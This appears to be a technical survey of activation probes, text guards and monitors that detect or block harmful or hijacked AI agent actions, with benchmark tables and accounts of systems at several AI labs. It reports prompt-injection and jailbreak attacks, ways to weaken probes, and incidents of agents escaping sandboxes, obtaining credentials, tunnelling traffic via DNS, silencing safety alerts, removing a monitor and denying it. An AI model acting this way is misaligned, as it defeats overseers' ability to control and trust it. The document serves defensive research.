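The test on agents used 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment, that the model could carry out through function calls. A harder version forced the model to begin its reply with the name of a function, which skips the point where it would normally refuse. Rerouting cut compliance in that version by more than 80%, and the model kept its performance on an ordinary function-calling benchmark.

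These requests came from the user and were obviously harmful. A bank transfer that an attacker requests through an injected file can look just like one the user wants. Zou and colleagues say their method targets content that a model should never produce, and a bank transfer is not that kind of content. Rerouting is therefore better suited to stopping an agent from helping with fraud than to stopping a hijacked agent from paying the wrong person.

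The paper also compares rerouting with probes that halt the model. The probes scored every token of the reply, and if any score exceeded the threshold, the software stopped the reply and substituted a refusal. The researchers set the thresholds so that both methods refused about the same number of ordinary chats. The table gives average attack success over five kinds of test, from plain harmful requests to computer-optimised attacks.

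| Defence | Mistral-7B: attacks that succeeded | Mistral-7B: ordinary chats refused | Llama-3-8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3-8B: ordinary chats refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Neural network probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Even a simple probe prevented most of the harmful replies when the software acted on its score. Rerouting did better on average, although the neural network probe beat it on two of the five tests with Mistral. The comparison favours the probes, because the attackers did not know to optimise against them. All these tests measured harmful text, so they don't show how well the probes would stop tool calls.

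Zou and colleagues focused on single-turn conversations. Later researchers found stronger attacks, including persistent multi-turn conversations, that still got harmful answers from rerouted models.

Rerouting also doesn't alert the surrounding software. If the model writes a garbled tool call, the call may fail to parse and do nothing, but the application can't distinguish this from an ordinary formatting error. The operator also can't loosen a threshold after training if the model garbles too many legitimate calls. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when rerouting has begun, so that the software can stop the reply and explain why. They show that the activations change sharply at that point, which should make such a probe easy to train.

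### A probe that adds a warning to the agent's reasoning

Dong and colleagues ran the fullest live test of an activation probe on tool-using agents. When their probe detects injected content, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, then lets the model continue from there rather than stopping it.

The probe reads the last token before the reply. It detects whether the agent has been exposed to an attack, not whether the agent has committed to carrying it out. The researchers trained it on eight combinations of task suite, attack wording and system prompt from AgentDojo, then tested it on 16 combinations in which the suite, wording and prompt were all new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909.

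The signal was present before the models learned to act as assistants. The researchers ran the same conversations through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Probes on these versions reached 0.964 and 0.945.

Yet the finished models often obeyed the attacker. To find out why, Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's context. A language model judge read the agent's reasoning and its next action. In 30.9% of the turns, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In another 47.0%, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but failed to defend itself, and sometimes carried out the attacker's instruction. It defended itself successfully in only the remaining 22.1%.

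The added passage is meant to make the agent act on what it has recognized. The software inserts it when the probe's score exceeds 0.5 and keeps it in place for the next three turns, in case the attack takes effect later. Sun and colleagues similarly chose an opening sentence to discourage unnecessary tool calls.

Dong and colleagues tested this on six models that were relatively easy to hijack. For each model and method, they ran 3,408 attacked trials from the eight hardest settings in the banking and travel suites, and 291 clean runs from all four suites. They compared adding the passage only when the probe triggered it with adding it at every turn, and with attaching a safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell of the table shows attack success, then the share of clean tasks completed.

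| Model | No defence | Reminder on tool results | Passage at every turn | Passage when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
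| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The last two columns show what the probe adds. Because the probe was mostly accurate, using it to trigger the passage prevented about as many attacks as including the passage at every turn, and lowered task completion far less. On Qwen3.5-2B, task completion fell by 0.7 percentage points when the probe triggered the passage and by 21.5 points when the passage appeared at every turn.

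The remaining drop is small but probably real for at least one model. With 291 clean runs, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. The 5.6-point drop on Qwen3.5-9B is more than twice its standard error if the runs are independent.

How much the probe helps depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the plain reminder already brought attack success to 0.1% or less, with similar task completion. The probe made a much larger difference on Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B. The experiment didn't include a text classifier that decides when to add the passage, so it doesn't show that the trigger has to read activations. Task completion was measured only on clean runs, so the results don't show how often the agents finished the user's work after resisting an attack.

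The model still makes the final decision, and 7.0% of attacked trials on GPT-oss-20B, about 240, ended in a successful attack.

Attackers who know of a probe can weaken it. Dong and colleagues rewrote injections until they fooled the agent, and separately told the model not to represent its awareness of the attack. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.956 or above on both models tested, but the researchers did not optimise the wording of either attack against the probes.

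### Judging an action unsafe and taking it anyway

The audited turns are one example of a wider problem. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) describes agents that correctly say, when asked, that a command to delete everything on a computer is dangerous. During a task, the same agents may miss such a risk or take the dangerous action themselves.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They presented each scenario in two forms. In one, the model gave a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK on a proposed tool call. In the other, it chose between that call and some alternatives. The researchers scored both answers:

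m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

m_A = ℓ(proposed call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call)

Here ℓ is the length-adjusted log-probability the model assigns to the text of a call, and the sum runs over the alternatives. A negative m_J means the model's verdict is BLOCK. A higher m_A means the model favors the proposed call more strongly.

In 60 test scenarios, a stated policy forbade the call but nothing would have prevented it from running. Qwen gave the right verdict and still preferred the forbidden call in 16 of them. Mistral did so in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

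Much of the information about danger was still present in the models' activations when they chose an action. The researchers trained a probe on activations from the verdict form and applied it, unchanged, to activations from the action form. On unfamiliar kinds of scenario, it separated permitted calls from forbidden ones with an AUROC of up to 0.875 on Qwen, 0.840 on Gemma and 0.756 on Mistral. These figures come from the best layers, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

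Next, the researchers found a direction in the activations that reliably pushed the verdict toward BLOCK, and added it while the model was choosing an action. At every strength they tried, it had less than 11% of the effect of a direction derived from the action choice itself. They also put the verdict and the choice in one continuous text and shifted the activation just before the verdict. The verdict's score changed a lot, but the later preference for the forbidden call changed no more than it did after a random shift.

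Chen and colleagues measured preferences between listed calls, not calls an agent made. Even so, their results suggest that strengthening a model's internal recognition of danger may do little to change its behaviour. An activation breaker could still use that recognition. If the probe detects it, the software can block a call the model would otherwise have made.

Written text had much more influence. When the researchers put a BLOCK verdict in the prompt, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. This may help explain why Dong and colleagues' passage worked, since it also reached the model as text.

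*PaaT* ("Probe as a Tool") tests whether a probe's signal should go to the agent or to the system around it. It lets an agent call probes like any other tool, to check its own confidence or how likely it is to refuse. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, this reduced compliance. But inserting the same signal into the context without the agent asking for it could increase compliance. When the surrounding system enforced the signal, compliance fell by more than half in small models, which had the weakest safety training.

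Inserting the signal had a harmful effect, which seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' success. A likely reason is that their passage told the model to resist injected instructions, whereas a bare score leaves the model to work out how to respond. The dangers also differ, because AgentHarm's harmful requests come from the user rather than from injected instructions.

A safety check that relies on the agent to query its own probe can fail, because an agent following an attacker's instructions may never make the query. Software can instead run the check before every tool call and act on the result without the agent's cooperation. *PaaT*'s result for small models is some evidence that this works.

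### A text guard that ends the run

*PROACT-Agent* shows how much enforcement outside the model can achieve without reading activations. Its guard is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the conversation after each tool result. If the guard classifies the conversation as unsafe, the software ends the run before the agent generates any more text.

The guard cut attack success from 20.82% to 0.40% across 10,439 attacked AgentDojo cases with a Qwen3-32B agent. All 42 attacks that still succeeded were in the travel suite. In the Slack suite, attack success fell from 56.62% to zero.

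The guard also wrongly ended 7 of 97 clean tasks. It had no chance to run in six of the 97, so its false-stop rate on the other 91 was 7.7%. Each check typically took about half a second, and over a second when the conversation was longer than 6,000 tokens. The guard needed 15.6 GiB of memory, while Dong and colleagues' linear probe would need a tiny fraction of that.

The attack figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Dong and colleagues deliberately chose the settings with the most successful attacks. *PROACT-Agent* adds a measured example of a hard stop. Once its guard fires, the agent has no chance to reason its way into obeying the attack. Nobody has shown that the same software would do equally well with an activation probe in place of the guard.

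The 0.40% figure also leaves out denial-of-service attacks, which aim to keep the agent from finishing its task and so succeed when the run is ended early. Anyone who knew that a company's agent stopped at the first sign of an injection could plant an obvious one on a web page and end every run in which the agent read that page.

The guard can prevent only the next call, whereas *PACE* (2026) checks each call and enforces its decision before the tool runs. It freezes the call's arguments, traces which earlier inputs could have influenced them, and compares the call's effects with what the user's request permits. Later stages read the frozen copy, never a value that the agent controls.

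An activation breaker needs the same protection, because the probe's score is useless if the application runs a different version of the call. Such a mismatch can easily arise. *PACE* tested a practical version of its system that may repair a call and dispatch it without certifying the repaired call, so the strongest guarantee doesn't cover the tested system.

### Responses to a trip and the cost of a false one

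An intervention can do damage even when the monitor behind it is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing ordinary tasks with no attacker. A small language model read the agent's text and predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.936 on unfamiliar tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

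On a question-answering benchmark called HotPotQA, both responses were disastrous for MiniMax-M2.1. Its success rate fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. GLM-4.7 started at 70.3% and lost at most 3.6 points. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how well each agent copes with being interrupted. They write the effect on the success rate as:

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

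The intervention raises the success rate only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without it, r is the share of those runs that it makes succeed, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it makes fail.

In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the intervention could raise the success rate only if at least 82% of runs were heading for failure. The actual share was 89%. With the same r and d, the intervention would have lowered the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds. For the pilot, the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

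Harmful actions are much rarer than failed tasks, but each one can cost far more. Suppose that preventing one harm is worth L completed tasks, and let p now be the share of runs that would end in harm, r the share of those harms prevented and d the share of harmless runs ruined. The intervention is worthwhile only if:

L > (1 − p)·d / (p·r)

If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a breaker that prevents 97% of harms and ruins 1.5% of harmless runs is worth using only if preventing one harm matters more than completing about 155 tasks. If a gentler response prevented as many harms but ruined only a tenth as many runs, the figure would fall to about 15. But a gentler response may also prevent fewer harms, which would raise the figure.

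Ending the run gives the strongest protection because the agent can't try again. But if the monitor trips by mistake, the user's task goes unfinished. This can leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started, for example if it had cancelled one flight but not yet booked another.

If the software refuses the call and lets the agent continue, a false trip does less harm. The agent may find another way to do the task or tell the user which step it couldn't complete. But a hijacked agent still has the attacker's text in its context and may write the same call in different words. If the breaker catches 90% of bad calls and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 27% chance of getting one through. The software should limit retries, or refuse further calls that would have the same effect. MiniMax-M2.1's results also show that some agents recover badly even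 when they can try again.

Prompting the agent to reflect did the least damage in Dong and colleagues' experiment, where false alarms mostly left the task intact. It therefore suits a probe that detects only exposure and so flags many safe runs. Vasudev and colleagues' warnings did much more damage, so an operator can't assume that adding text is harmless. Reflection also can't guarantee that a call won't run, because the agent may reflect and still obey the attacker. A second check before dispatch could catch those cases.

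Asking a person to approve the call lets the task continue without leaving the decision to the model. Each false trip takes up the reviewer's time and makes the agent wait. A 5% false-positive rate would produce 500 false trips in 10,000 calls, which would take more than four hours to review at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless calls may also approve the harmful one without reading it closely. The request needs to show the recipient, the amount or the files affected, because a summary written by a hijacked agent could hide them. Approval is easiest to justify for calls that are rare and hard to undo, such as a large transfer or the deletion of a database.

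## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both run activation probes on live traffic, and Anthropic tested one on its production traffic for a month. In all three designs, the probe mainly flags cases that need a closer look. Anthropic's system can cut off a chatbot's reply partway through, and OpenAI's can alert staff to a misbehaving agent. But neither the papers Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in January 2026 nor the accounts of OpenAI's system describe a probe that halts an individual tool call.

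### Passing uncertain scores to a language model

Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of serving it if the two models are equally capable, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A cascade avoids most of that cost. In the version that McKenzie and colleagues studied in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe scores everything, and a language model examines only the conversations on which the probe is uncertain. If the probe costs c_p per conversation, the language model costs c_m, and the probe passes on a share q, the average cost is:

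cost = c_p + q·c_m

A probe needs so little compute that c_p hardly affects the total. Passing 5% of conversations to the language model uses almost exactly 5% as much compute as having it read them all. To save more, an operator has to pass on fewer conversations, because a smaller probe would make no noticeable difference.

This design can't correct a confident mistake. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a very low score, the language model never sees it.

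### Google DeepMind: attacks hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues applied the cascade to requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's main language model. Their probe reads one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes the prompt. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software can apply a safeguard. The researchers write that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe that reads the prompt can stop a reply before it starts, but it scores the user's request, not a tool call that an agent has chosen to make.

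They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack 2. At that threshold, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts in the test data. This is not the refusal rate for live users, because the laboratory may set a different threshold for them.

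The probe also had to work on prompts of up to about a million tokens, although the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. To test the probe on long prompts, the researchers placed attack requests before, after or between the contents of whole software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
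|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weight for each token) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Probe that adds the highest token scores from 20 scoring rules | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
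| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The first two probes failed because a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose that 100 attack tokens each score +10 and every other token in a 900,000-token prompt scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack. An attention probe can give each attack token more weight, say, 150 times the weight of any other token. The attack tokens would hold 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but less than 2% in the 900,000-token prompt.

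Taking the highest score removes the dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a spuriously high score, just as more checks on an agent produce more false alarms. The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. An agent's context also grows with each tool result, so a breaker trained on short agent runs could fail through either dilution or spuriously high scores.

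The selected probe did worse on other kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. A cascade of the two, which passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower overall error than either alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

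### Anthropic: halting replies about weapons

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, before the sigmoid:

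z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe therefore still counts for more than half of the decision after it passes a case on. This helps because the mistakes of the probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. Two chemistry conversations might begin identically, and only one might end with instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by:

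w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

z̄_t is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. A position with an averaged score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one at −4. Training therefore barely penalizes low scores on the harmless opening, but heavily penalizes a confident high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A breaker that acted on the probe alone at this threshold would therefore have refused about 110 times as much traffic as the full system. The full system's false-refusal rate was at most 0.05%, and it was lower if some of the flagged requests were real attempts to learn about weapons.

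Anthropic reported in 2025 that an earlier version of the defence refused 0.38% of traffic. In the new paper's comparison, however, the older design refused 0.073%, and a single language-model classifier with no probe refused 0.038%. On those figures, adding the probe did not reduce refusals, but it clearly reduced the computation needed.

The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as that single classifier, and about one-eighth as much as a cascade of two language-model classifiers. The second saving follows from the cascade formula. In the older cascade, the first classifier read all traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that, leaving about 23% of the original total. The share of traffic passed to the second classifier also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, a factor of 0.55, which reduces the 23% to about 13%, or one-eighth.

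The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. No single jailbreak drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the older design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7. Even at that rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if discoveries are independent.

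Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their offline jailbreak tests to 20,000 tokens, so those tests can't show whether Anthropic's probe would work on the long prompts Google DeepMind used. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores with a moving average. In Kramár and colleagues' test, a linear probe that also did this missed few long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. Anthropic's probe might do better because it was trained differently.

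This system stops text output. The testers asked it questions about weapons and did not try to hijack an agent that uses tools. The paper covers only these weapons, so it does not establish whether Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse include probes that block an agent's tool calls in real time.

### OpenAI: probes as the first of four layers

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes guard against misuse by users. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither system addresses misalignment, including the possibility that a model learns during training to evade a probe. OpenAI's system looks for misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, acting without authorization or manipulating an evaluation.

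OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes what each does:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes that flag suspicious patterns.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs events and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
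- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms, since each one only leads to another review. OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article on the system, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

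The sample helps measure what the probes miss, because each case of misconduct found in it represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. But it is unlikely to catch any particular case, since an incident that evades the probes has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If sampling is independent, it takes 14 such incidents for the chance of catching at least one to pass 50%.

Two of the most important kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the language-model reviewer. They are frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful behavior, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean they would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter. The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarize earlier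 work to free up space in their context. A single turn can include many tool calls, so the calls may already have run by the time the reviewer checks them.

### An alarm after 30 minutes

OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026. Agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained credentials there. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluation.

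OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behavior through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this test. The test also covered the whole system, so it doesn't show what the probes contributed.

An incident in September gives some evidence that the alarm works. During a training run, a model reached the internet by disguising its traffic as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If OpenAI's training runs already bypassed the probes at that time, only the later layers detected the traffic.

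In both cases the system alerted people only after the agent had escaped. The probes are probably fast enough to flag a tool call before it runs. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, they read every token the model generates, so a suspicious score could be available before the agent finishes writing the call. But in OpenAI's system a high score only starts a review, and the agent can continue in the meantime. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, but that only prevents the agent's later actions.

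A 30-minute delay is acceptable when the damage takes longer than that or staff can undo it. The replayed alert looks useful because the Hugging Face attack took more than a day to develop. But an agent can delete a database with one call. In half an hour, an agent that makes a call every ten seconds can make 180 calls, and a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 225 gigabytes of data out of a company, which nobody can recall afterwards. *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026) lists data theft, including theft of a model's own weights, among the harms for which monitoring after the fact is not enough.

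The real delay can also be much longer than 30 minutes. False alarms are common enough that OpenAI lets alerts wake staff only for frontier training. For other traffic, alerts reach people during working hours, and for internal Codex use they are switched off. The July incident began in an evaluation. Under these rules, an alert from an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is longer than the 30-hour lead. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

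An agent can also disable a monitor or its alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that a researcher had told not to post in Slack. The agent eventually applied this rule to automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it emptied the lists of people who receive them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one was notified. In another case, an agent removed the monitor from a piece of software and then denied it when the user asked. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and nothing stopped the runs automatically.

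METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, found a related weakness in the version of the system that OpenAI used until 21 July. That version reviewed an agent only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off the review indefinitely by continuing to work. A breaker that checks every call before it runs would not have this weakness. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems that METR and Redwood found.

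OpenAI limits what an agent can do before a monitor raises an alarm by restricting the agent's environment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes disconnecting the computers used for frontier training from the internet.

An alarm also has an advantage over a breaker during training. If a model earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor fires and keeps the example in the training data. A breaker would make it difficult to keep the reward unchanged, because blocking a call can make the task fail and so lower the reward. The model could then learn to avoid whatever sets off the probe.

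OpenAI also runs an adapted version for customers who use its most capable cyber models with tools. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This is the closest of OpenAI's uses to an activation breaker, though it is unclear from either press account whether the pause comes before or after the suspicious call runs.

### The monitors that block single calls

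Both OpenAI and Anthropic have products that stop individual actions. According to Remedios and colleagues, the most widely used are Auto Mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Guardian (which OpenAI also calls Auto-Review) in Codex. Each uses a separate classifier based on a language model to check a proposed action, such as a command, against a set of rules. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and proposes a different action. After a certain number of blocks, the monitor ends the session.

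Neither description involves a probe. A language model suits this job because the operator can change a rule by rewriting it, without the new labelled examples a probe would need. It can also give the agent a reason for its decision, while a probe gives only a score. After the two cases of disabled monitoring, OpenAI specifically instructed Auto-Review to block attempts to switch monitoring off.

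Anthropic also has an alarm for its internal agents that uses language models weaker than the ones they monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that these models review transcripts after the fact. For part of the traffic, they read only a 0.2% sample. That part included incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

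A laboratory could combine the two approaches in a cascade, in which the blocking classifier checks only the calls that a probe flags. If the probe flagged 5.5% of calls, as Anthropic's did with conversations, and each classifier check took a second, the average delay would be 0.055 seconds per call. The probe would have to miss very few harmful calls, because any call it didn't flag would run without the classifier checking it. OpenAI already requires Auto-Review for all internal Codex use, but it doesn't currently run its probes on that traffic.
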